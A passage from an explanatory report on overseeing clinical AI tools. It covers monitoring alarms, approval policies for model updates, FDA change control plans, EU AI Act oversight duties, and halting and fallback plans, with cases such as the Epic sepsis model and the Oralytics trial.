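Even simple charts create work, and the work grows with the number of tools. A hospital with 30 AI tools, each with 500 labelled cases a month and an alarm threshold of 4, would get about two false alarms a month. Raising every threshold to 5 would cut that to about two every three months, but detecting a doubling of the error rate would take about 505 labelled cases instead of 380. Raising the threshold only for tools whose errors do little harm makes more sense.

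Someone also has to respond to the alarm. IHI describes organisations that assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. All three are useful because the same alarm can result from a change in treatment, a flaw in the labels or a broken data feed, and one person is unlikely to recognise all of these causes. One of the three still needs the authority to restrict or stop the system while the others investigate.

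## Approving what the system has learned

An alarm often leads to retraining the system, and the new version may be worse than the old one for at least some patients. Somebody therefore has to be able to reject an update, or reverse it after release.

### From candidate to release

A hospital and its developer can divide an update into five steps:

1. **Freeze a candidate.** The developer saves the model together with its thresholds and the code that prepares its inputs, and nobody changes the package afterwards. If the system learns continuously, the developer copies it at a chosen moment and tests the copy.
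2. **Test it on fresh cases.** These are labelled cases that the developer has not used for training or for any earlier test.
3. **Run it silently.** The candidate scores live cases, but clinicians see only the current version's output.
4. **Release it in stages.** One department, or a tenth of patients, gets the new version first.
5. **Keep the old version ready.** Staff can switch back to it without waiting for the developer.

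A named person decides after each test and each stage whether to continue. If that person makes no decision, the old version stays.

The silent run can supply the fresh cases, and it needs little expert time. In an invented example, a department runs two versions of the head-CT tool side by side for five months, on 15,000 scans of which 600 contain a bleed. The versions disagree on 150 scans. Neuroradiologists re-read only those, because scans on which the versions agree can't make one more accurate than the other. They find 15 bleeds that only the new version caught and nine that only the old one caught. That is a gain of 1 percentage point in sensitivity, and the department can be 95% confident that the true change is no worse than a loss of about 0.3 points. The re-reading doesn't show how many bleeds both versions missed.

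Releasing a new version in stages shows how clinicians respond to its outputs, which a silent run cannot do, and limits the damage from a serious fault. If the department has 3,000 patients a month and uses the new version for a tenth of them, a fault that seriously harms 2% of patients would almost certainly appear within a month, and would harm about six patients rather than 60. Rarer faults could easily escape notice, because finding no serious errors in 300 patients shows only that the rate is below about 1%.

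Switching back to the old version can be difficult. It needs its old thresholds, and it may no longer be able to read the images if the hospital has replaced a scanner. Keeping the old version running silently after the new one replaces it would reveal such problems early. The hospital also has to know which records each version learned from. If faulty records caused the problem and stay in the training data, the next version will have the same fault.

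### How careful approvals can add up to a decline

Suppose the head-CT tool finds 90% of bleeds, and the hospital accepts any new version that is no more than 2 percentage points worse than the last. Some margin is necessary, because no test can prove that two versions are equal. But after five approvals, the tool could be finding only 80% of bleeds, even though every version passed. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which happens when a slightly inferior drug becomes the standard for testing the next one.

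Five losses of 2 points in a row would be very unlikely. If the test allows a 5% chance of error, a version that is really 2 points worse has only a 5% chance of passing. But if a developer submits ten such versions, each tested on new cases, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Versions with smaller losses are much more likely to pass. With 1,600 bleeds to test on and disagreement on 4% of them, a version that is 1 point worse would pass almost two times in three.

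In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated six approval policies. A new version was acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and better on at least one of them. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse switched with each update. Each update traded one measure for the other, but two together left the model 1.25 points worse on both.

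The table gives the sensitivity under each policy in three of the simulations.

| Policy | Final sensitivity when proposals slowly get worse | Final sensitivity when proposals improve, then rise and fall | Average sensitivity when the developer retrains on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Useless model | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
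| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| The same, with a budget that grows after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

(The error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals over a fixed period, so a developer can't get a poor version through merely by making many proposals.)

Comparing every update with the original version prevents small losses from accumulating. In the first simulation, the policy that did this lost about 1 point of sensitivity, while the policy that compared updates only with the last version lost 7. But a fixed original baseline doesn't protect later gains. In the second simulation, the original was poor, so versions much worse than the current one could still beat it. The policy that used only this baseline approved about 42 updates and ended 5 points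 below the policies that also used later versions for comparison.

Comparing each candidate with every approved version avoided both problems, though it slowed improvement. Approving everything gave the best results when nearly every proposal was better than the last, but a hospital can't know beforehand that proposals will be that good. A reasonable compromise is to compare each candidate with the original and with the best version so far.

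The hospital should run all three on the same recent cases rather than use old test results. If the patients have become harder to diagnose, a candidate that finds 88% of bleeds may look worse than an original that once found 90%, even though the original would now find only 85%. The hospital also needs the absolute limit in its quality guarantee, because a candidate can beat every earlier version and still be too poor to use.

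All these policies depend on the patients staying much the same, and the earlier guarantees hold only if the distribution of the data doesn't change. When the researchers simulated changing conditions, in which sometimes one version was better and sometimes another, the error budget failed. The system ended with a version at 63% sensitivity, while the original would have had 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem.

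Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. They also point out that a manufacturer may gain from an update that doesn't help patients, for example by advertising it as an improvement or making it harder for competitors to compare their products with one that keeps changing. This is a good reason to require developers to prove that an update is better on some measure, rather than just not much worse.

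### Why test cases wear out

A comparison becomes unreliable when a developer keeps reusing the same test cases. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the head-CT tool on the same 200 bleeds. Each version finds 90% of bleeds in the long run, but luck moves its score on this test by a couple of points in either direction. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will score about 94%. On 200 new bleeds, that version would score 90% on average. Versions of one model usually share many errors, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

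This can happen even when nobody cheats, because a developer who sees which test cases the model got wrong will naturally try to fix them. The test then measures how well the model handles cases the developer has studied. The error budgets above work only because each test uses monitoring data that staff collected after the developer proposed the model.

The supply of fresh cases limits how often a hospital can safely update the system. If the versions disagree on 4% of bleeds and the margin is 2 points, an equally good candidate needs about 620 bleeds for an 80% chance of passing. A department that sees 120 a month would take five months to collect them. With a margin of 4 points, it would need only about 155 bleeds, or five to six weeks, but much worse versions could also pass. A developer who wants to retrain every month would therefore do better to pool cases from several hospitals.

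### A correction that keeps learning

Five months is a long time to use a model whose predicted risks are wrong. In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) designed a more limited kind of learning that can continue without separate approval for each change. Two of the four researchers work at the FDA.

In the simplest version, the original model stays locked, and a small correction adjusts the risk that it predicts:

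corrected risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−a − b × s))

Here s is the original prediction, written as the logarithm of the odds. If the original is well calibrated, a starts at 0 and b at 1, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Lowering a to −0.5 would turn a predicted risk of 30% into 21%, and a risk of 60% into 48%.

The method begins with a prior, which gives the probability of different values of a and b before any new data arrive. The prior is centred on the original model. Each time a patient's outcome becomes known, the method updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem and uses them for the next prediction. A narrow prior keeps the corrected model close to the original until there is a lot of evidence against the original. A second version assumes that the best correction may change from time to time, so it adapts faster but reacts more to chance.

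The researchers prove a limit on how much worse the corrected model can be than the locked one. They measure the error of each prediction as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a patient develops the disease, a predicted risk of 80% has an error of 0.22 and a predicted risk of 20% has an error of 1.61. The user picks a margin for the corrected model's average excess error and chooses a prior narrow enough to stay within it. In most of their tests, the margin was 5% of the locked model's initial error.

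For the basic method, the excess shrinks roughly in line with

(d/T) × log(1 + T/d)

where d is the number of adjustable values and T is the number of patients. With two values, this gives 0.022 after 500 patients and 0.0017 after 10,000. With 12 values and 500 patients it gives 0.09. These figures leave out constants, so they show only the pattern: the guarantee is useful for a small correction and weak for one with many variables.

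A locked model would satisfy this limit but never improve, so the researchers also prove a limit on how much worse the method can perform than the best corrections someone could have chosen with hindsight.

The proofs make no assumption about how the patients change or how good the original model is. They would hold even if an opponent picked the patients. This is a much stronger position than that of the approval policies, but it has conditions:

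- The hospital has to record the true outcomes. If doctors prevent some of them by acting on the prediction, the correction will learn the wrong lesson, as the retrained sepsis alert did.
- The limit applies to the average over the whole period. In the simulations, calibration got worse for a short time at the start, before enough data had arrived.
- It also applies to the average over all patients. With a 5% margin, a group that makes up a tenth of patients could see its own error rise by half, if it started at the average and nothing changed for everyone else.

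In one simulation, giving the smaller group its own correction improved its calibration but made the larger group's worse than under a shared correction. On an index of calibration error where 0 is perfect, a shared correction from the second version of the method reduced the error from 1.37 to 0.59 for a group with 20% of patients, and from 0.61 to 0.18 for the rest. When the correction took group membership into account, the smaller group's error fell further to 0.50, while the larger group's rose to 0.23. To guarantee a limit for each group, the hospital would have to run the method separately in each.

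They then tried the method on records of 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco between 2012 and 2020, using a model that predicts a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Diagnosis rates fell during this period, so the locked model increasingly overestimated risk. The locked model's calibration index averaged 1.53, compared with 0.69 for the basic method and 0.45 for the one that assumes change. The ability to rank patients by risk barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.907 at most.

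Better ranking required a new model. The ranking score rose to about 0.925 when the method combined the original model with a second one that the researchers refitted every 270 admissions. The refitted model alone ranked equally well but was less well calibrated, and nothing limited how bad it could become. These tests used old records, so no doctor acted on the corrected risks.

The correction is easier to oversee because it has only two parameters, a and b. A hospital could plot them every week, require a review if either leaves an agreed range, and restore the original model by setting a back to 0 and b back to 1. The overseer would then approve the learning rule and its limits rather than every change the rule makes.

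### Plans that a regulator authorises in advance

In the United States, changes to an authorised device generally require another submission to FDA, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. In 2019 FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer get approval for specified changes before making them. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

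The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts. The table applies them to the head-CT tool, using invented criteria.

| Part of the plan | Contents | Head-CT illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes that the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the same type of model on new scans, up to twice a year |
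| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release | Test on at least 620 new bleeds. The 95% lower bound on the change in sensitivity must be above −2 points against both the original and the best version so far |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks | Retraining may reduce sensitivity after brain surgery, so the new version must also pass a separate test on those patients |

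FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, but only if it follows the plan exactly, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The impact assessment must consider the changes both individually and together. The manufacturer must also tell users about updates and give each version a new device identifier, so a hospital can at least find out which version it has.

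Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that a plan should contain a limited number of specific modifications. A promise to keep improving the model is not enough. Some changes fit such a plan better than others. One example is ContaCT, software that alerts a specialist when a brain scan suggests a blocked large vessel. In its original evaluation, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. Retraining it on more images would be fairly easy to describe and test in advance. Feng and colleagues point out that adding data from patients' health records would need more care, because what hospitals record and what they leave blank change over time.

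The choice of baseline matters even more in a plan than in a single approval, because the manufacturer may use the same criteria many times. If the plan compares each version only with the previous one, FDA could authorise a gradual decline in which every version passes. A hospital should ask for the numerical criteria before it buys the device, because "comparable performance" does not show whether a 2-point loss would pass.

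Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI devices don't use such plans, and called this a missed opportunity (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* cites a count by Brendan O'Leary, a former FDA official, of roughly three dozen authorised devices with plans. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* cites a Congressional Research Service figure of about 1,450 authorised AI devices in June 2026. Together, these counts suggest that about 2.5% of authorised AI devices have plans, but this is only a rough guide because the counts may come from different dates.

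One plausible reason is that a manufacturer has to know what it will want to change before seeing how the device performs. A plan is most useful for routine retraining and least useful for unexpected problems.

### Rules and proposals in 2026

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the law) don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't trigger a new assessment. The Act also requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The retrained sepsis alert has this kind of feedback loop, so a plan for such an alert would need to explain how retraining accounts for treatment.

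In the United Kingdom, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. One was that a system should receive authorisation in stages, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the sign that learner drivers display on their cars. The stages resemble the gates in Utah, with a regulator in charge of them. They would be of little use if the regulator could not move a system back a stage. The Commission also recommended stronger enforcement powers for the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, according to the government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*.

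FDA asked in August 2026 how it should regulate devices built on generative AI, such as chatbots that assess symptoms. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible controls on updates, from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before each change. FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring might include repeating the original tests periodically and having clinicians review a sample of real outputs.

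These texts differ in legal force:

| Text | Legal force |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law, although the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply |
| FDA guidance on change plans | Recommendations, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may need a new submission |
| FDA discussion paper on generative devices | None. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments are due by 19 October 2026 |
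| UK Commission's recommendations | Advice. The government said that it would respond separately |

People who advise manufacturers disagree about FDA's proposed exchange. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues strongly for it, on the grounds that a study before release measures one version at one moment, while monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, and it also says the change would save them money. Lenz, in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), is more doubtful that the exchange will happen. She notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data from after release to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

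Monitoring is needed because an early test goes out of date. But in the earlier alarm example, a hospital that labelled one case in ten would see 3,800 patients before it noticed that the error rate had doubled. Accepting more uncertainty at release is therefore reasonable only if someone has already agreed to pay for the labels and the device is introduced to the first patients in small stages.

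### When the supplier changes the model

All of these controls depend on someone at the hospital or the manufacturer knowing about the update. Both may be unaware of it when a device sends queries to a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company runs on its own computers. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the model's developer, rather than the device's manufacturer, may start a change, but the manufacturer remains responsible for showing that the device is safe.

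Some of these changes have nothing to do with medical accuracy. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a supplier's model can affect what a device refuses to answer and how its output is formatted. Suppose a tool like AI Consult checks for the word "red" in the model's reply before it shows a warning. If an update makes the model write "urgent" instead, the warnings stop, and clinicians may assume there is no problem. An update that makes a model more cautious about discussing overdoses could also stop it from warning about a dangerous dose.

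FDA has asked manufacturers how they could detect such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. In 2024, Innolitics proposed to FDA that a manufacturer repeat a fixed test every night. As a hypothetical example, a hospital might send the same 500 archived cases to the tool each night and compare the alert colours with stored results. Generative models can give different answers to the same question, so suppose that 3% of the colours, or 15 cases, normally differ. If the hospital investigates whenever 27 or more differ, it will get about one false alarm a year. If an update doubles the rate of differences to 6%, the test has about a 75% chance of detecting it on the first night.

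The hospital can use the same cases every night, because the aim is to notice a change rather than to prove an improvement. It should keep the cases private so that they don't end up in the supplier's training data. A change in the results doesn't show whether the new model is better or worse, and the 500 cases may include none of the rare ones in which it has become dangerous. An alert from the nightly test should therefore start the approval process described above.

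FDA has also suggested a voluntary file in which suppliers could give the agency confidential information about their models, including any commitment to announce updates. Innolitics quotes FDA's concern that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. If a supplier doesn't offer the commitment this way, a device maker would have to get it by contract, and a small company may have little bargaining power with a large supplier.

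The contract should allow pinning, which means the manufacturer can keep using a fixed, dated version of the model, and should require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing that version. Without pinning, the fifth step of the approval process is impossible because the old version no longer exists. If a proper comparison takes five months and the supplier gives only 30 days' notice, the hospital will have to switch before the test is finished. It should then go back to checking every output before anyone acts on it, until the new version is approved.

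## Halting, restricting and falling back

When a system may be doing harm, a hospital can respond in several ways. Going back to checking every output is a fairly mild response. Turning the system off is the most drastic, but it isn't always the safest, because patients lose whatever benefit the system was providing.

### Six responses to an alarm

An alarm only shows that something may be wrong. Unless the hospital has already decided who acts and how fast, the response will depend on who is on duty. The table gives an invented plan for the head-CT tool.

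| Response | What changes | Owner | Deadline | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Nothing yet. Staff check the data feed, the labels and the mix of patients | Data scientist | Start the same day, report in 5 working days | Staff have fixed the cause, or a fresh sample has few errors |
| Restore full review | A radiologist reads every scan promptly, whatever its score | Head of radiology | 1 hour | The tool passes its original gate again |
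| Restrict | The tool stops scoring postoperative scans | Clinical lead | Same shift | The tool meets the bound for those patients on new cases |
| Freeze learning | The current version runs on without updates | IT lead | 1 hour | Staff have removed the faulty records, and a new candidate passes the update tests |
| Revert | The previous version returns, with its old thresholds | IT lead, with the clinical lead's agreement | 4 hours | The newer version passes the full approval process |
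| Stop | Radiologists use an unsorted worklist | Any radiologist on duty | 10 minutes | The tool passes a silent run and its gate, and the clinical lead and safety office both sign |

These responses suit different faults. Freezing helps when new records are corrupting the model, as with the sepsis alert that learned from patients whom doctors had already treated. It doesn't correct errors the model has already learned, and if the patients have changed, it prevents the model from adapting to them. Reverting undoes a bad update, but if a new scanner caused the errors, the old version will probably make them too. A hospital that doesn't know the cause should choose a response that limits the harm whatever the cause, usually full review, a restriction or a stop.

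The plan should also say what happens if a deadline is missed, because an open investigation can otherwise become a reason to leave the system running. For example, if the data scientist has not reported after five days, the plan could require full review from the sixth.

### When to halt during an investigation

Suppose that a sound tool prevents 5 harms per 1,000 patients compared with the fallback, and a degraded one adds 10. Both figures are invented. Let p be the chance that the tool really has degraded. For every 1,000 patients, leaving it on adds 10p harms on average and prevents 5(1 − p). The hospital should halt when

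10p > 5(1 − p)

which means when p is above one third. If a sound tool prevents B harms and a degraded one adds D, the threshold is B/(B + D). A tool that does little good therefore needs little evidence against it. If B were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 9%.

The more frequent false alarms are, the less an alarm should raise p. In the earlier example, the tool deteriorated about once every 20,000 cases, and a CUSUM chart set at 4 gave a false alarm about every 7,800 labelled cases. If staff label every case, they get about 2.6 false alarms for each real one, so an alarm has a 28% chance of being real. With these harms, an alarm alone justifies a halt only if there are fewer than two false alarms for each real one.

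| Alarm height | False alarms per real one, all cases labelled | Chance that the alarm is real | Chance if staff label one case in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 | 11% | 56% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 28% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 53% | 92% |

Alarms are more credible when labels are scarce, because labelling fewer cases reduces the number of false alarms but not how often the tool deteriorates. When labels are scarce, alarms also arrive late, after thousands of patients, which is another reason to act on them at once.

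The hospital can also restore full review, a middle option between leaving the tool on and halting it. Suppose that reviewers catch 60% of the extra harms from a degraded tool, and that the time they spend on review leads to 1 harm per 1,000 patients elsewhere. Full review is then the best choice when p is between 17% and 44%. Below that range the tool can run as usual during the investigation, and above it the hospital should halt the tool. If reviewers catch only 30%, full review is never the better choice, and the hospital should halt the tool once p exceeds one third. A department that has never measured its reviewers' catch rate can't know whether full review would be an effective precaution.

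New evidence should change the decision quickly. After an alarm with a 28% chance of being real, staff could label 200 fresh cases, leaving out the ones that set it off. If the true error rate is either the acceptable 2% or the unacceptable 4%, the results translate as follows:

- Four errors lower the chance of real degradation to about 10%, so the tool can run as usual.
- Five or six errors put it at 18% or 31%, so full review should continue.
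- Seven errors raise it to 48%, so the hospital should halt.

Switching to the fallback carries its own risk of harm, since staff make mistakes while they adjust. If the switch causes one harm, the basic halting threshold rises from 33% to 47% when the investigation will cover 500 patients, and to 35% when it will cover 5,000.

These percentages are rough because systems degrade gradually, and more for some patients than for others. Few hospitals have good estimates of B and D either, but a hospital that has never checked whether its tool prevents harm has a weak case for keeping it on after an alarm.

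### The Epic sepsis model

In April 2020 the University of Michigan halted its use of a sepsis alert that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, had released the model behind the alert in 2018. The model recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic, based on three sites, put the model's ability to rank patients by risk at 0.76 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

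Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 Michigan hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). About 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. In 183 of the flagged hospitalisations, or about one in 38, the patient had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

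Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the gap came from how sepsis was labelled. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites individual results elsewhere from 0.47 to 0.83, and the meta-analysis, which pooled external tests covering 922,754 patients, got 0.65.

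Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission because nurses were getting too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, write that the hospital's AI governing committee, which one of them chaired, made the decision. They say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was raising spurious alerts. The Michigan validation didn't prompt the halt, because it was published more than a year later, in June 2021.

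The count from 24 hospitals supports the nurses' complaint about volume. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. It's less clear that the alerts had become less accurate, because the remaining patients were sicker after hospitals cancelled planned surgery, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They also did not study whether the pause helped or harmed patients.

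A preset threshold on alert volume might have brought the decision forward. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with alerts stayed between 9% and 10%. It reached 15% in the week that began 14 days after that case. A hospital that followed this average and had agreed to review the model at 15% would have started its review about a week before Michigan's pause. Such a threshold needs no labels, and it would have been useful even if every alert was correct, because staff can respond to only a limited number.

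Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee decommissioned the model, but Michigan later used it again. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan was using the original model for live alerts before it switched to version 2, which Epic had released in 2022. Neither account of the 2020 halt gives a condition for restarting.

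Version 2 uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 at ranking patients, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 at the same sites. This is an improvement, although the test left out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. When each hospital set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the rest were false alarms.

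The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. The hospitals kept version 1 running silently after the switch, which let them compare the two versions and would have made it easier to go back. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

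### Oralytics: fallbacks for an algorithm that keeps learning

Oralytics is a programme that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. An algorithm decides twice a day whether to send each person a prompt. It is updated every Sunday with data from all participants, including readings from their electric toothbrushes. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles, each taking part for 70 days.

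The researchers had registered the algorithm in advance and wanted to avoid changing it by hand during the trial. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe three fallbacks that took over automatically:

1. Each morning the algorithm prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days. If a phone couldn't fetch a new schedule, it kept using the last one.
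2. If the algorithm couldn't build a schedule, the software decided each prompt by the equivalent of a coin toss.
3. If data were missing or malformed, the software stored them but did not let the algorithm learn from them.

The stored schedule became less personalized as it aged. It used current data for the first day, the last known brushing record for the rest of the first two weeks, and a coin toss after that. This is sensible because old information about someone's brushing gradually becomes useless.

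Monitoring software also emailed the engineers when something failed. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, sort problems into three grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | A participant gets far too many or too few prompts, or the database fails to save data | Immediate email and urgent repair |
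| Yellow | The algorithm can't learn or personalise, but the fallbacks still work | Immediate email, less urgent repair |
| Green | The problem could distort later analysis | Staff record it |

Seven recorded engineering incidents triggered a fallback during the trial. The largest were two outages of the algorithm's server, which affected 23 people in November 2023 and 24 people in January 2024. Their phones kept using the old schedules. In a smaller incident, the algorithm couldn't get one participant's app data. The engineers found that as more people joined, the software was sending more requests per minute than another component allowed, and they made the requests more efficient.

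The fallbacks did not prevent a different failure. Clinic staff noticed on a dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the component that passed its schedules to the phones did not wait long enough to receive them all, so it sent some people blank ones. Engineers fixed it the next business day. The fallback probably didn't help because a blank schedule replaced the old one as if it were valid.

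The researchers graded this incident green because the algorithm hadn't caused it and they could adjust the analysis. But the participants got no prompts, the same result as in a red problem. A hospital should grade incidents by what happens to the patient, whichever component is at fault. The fallbacks also couldn't recover data that the system saved incorrectly, so the researchers had to leave 7 of the 79 participants out of their analysis.

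*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes another trial by the same research group, the pilot of MiWaves, an app to help young adults use less cannabis. The algorithm and the software that delivered the prompts ran on one computer, and both crashed when it ran short of memory. A fallback on that computer would have failed too. In the group's trial of HeartSteps, which encourages walking, step counts that arrived late overwrote the estimates the algorithm had used in their place, so nobody could later reconstruct some of its decisions. Before staff revert or restart a system, they should save a copy of its version, inputs and logs.

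### When an insulin pump loses its sensor

A system that sends toothbrushing prompts can fall back on a coin toss to decide whether to send one, because neither choice is dangerous. An automated insulin system needs a more carefully chosen fallback. When its glucose sensor stops sending readings, the algorithm can't calculate whether the wearer needs more insulin or less. But turning the pump off isn't safe, because someone with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin.

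After a short gap in glucose readings, commercial systems generally warn the wearer and deliver background insulin at a rate that no longer responds to glucose. The Omnipod 5 compares the rate its algorithm has learned with the rate the wearer or clinician programmed, and delivers the lower of the two. Using the lower rate risks high blood sugar to avoid a dangerous low while no one is monitoring glucose. Once warned, the wearer can measure glucose with a finger prick and take over dosing.

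The programmed rate can go out of date. A child may grow for a year while the algorithm adapts and nobody changes the manual settings, which matter only when the sensor fails. Clinicians should therefore update them at the quarterly review.

A sensor that sends wrong readings is harder to handle than one that sends none. If it reads too high, the algorithm may give too much insulin while the system appears to work normally, much as the blank schedules in Oralytics looked valid.

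### Automatic stops and human ones

The pump has to switch by itself, because its wearer may be asleep. In drug trials, people judge whether to stop. A data-monitoring committee of independent clinicians and statisticians reviews the accumulating results at agreed times, while the company and the treating doctors usually don't see which treatment is ahead. The trial's protocol sets a statistical boundary in advance. Under one common rule, the committee considers stopping early for benefit only if chance alone would produce so large a difference in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. The committee treats the boundary as guidance, so it may recommend continuing because side effects are still unclear, or stopping before the boundary is reached because of a few unexplained deaths.

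Stock exchanges use automatic stops because prices can collapse before a committee could meet. On American exchanges, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. These circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020. They act fast and treat everyone alike, but they halt justified selling as well as panic. They can also change behaviour before they trigger. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, amid concern that traders were rushing to sell before the halt. Similarly, hospital staff who dread a stop might record fewer errors as the error count approaches the threshold.

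How quickly harm accumulates should usually determine whether the switch to full review is automatic or decided by a committee. If a head-CT tool is used on 100 patients a day and a degraded version adds 10 harms per 1,000 patients, waiting four days for a committee leads to four more harms. An automatic switch takes only staff time, so a false alarm does little damage. For a slow and ambiguous problem, such as a small rise in readmissions, a committee can check whether something else caused it.

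Many systems need both automatic and human halts. Software can stop the system at once, and a person can decide within a day whether to continue the stop. A person should always decide when to restart, because a faulty model will still be faulty after a pause. A stock market can reopen after a 15-minute halt because the halt is meant to give traders time to think.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

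European law will require a way to stop some of these systems. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI, which includes most medical devices whose AI needs an outside body's assessment. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
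- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A safe state matters most for an insulin pump, where it means a fallback dose rather than no dose. For the head-CT tool, it would mean a worklist that radiologists can use. A stop button that left them with no list would be hard to defend as safe.

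Article 26 separately requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider can therefore meet its duty by supplying a working stop button, while the hospital fails in its own because the radiologist on shift isn't allowed to press it.

These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law of July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act generally covers devices already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin. A locked tool could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years, while a learning tool could come under it after a major redesign.

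### Who may stop the system

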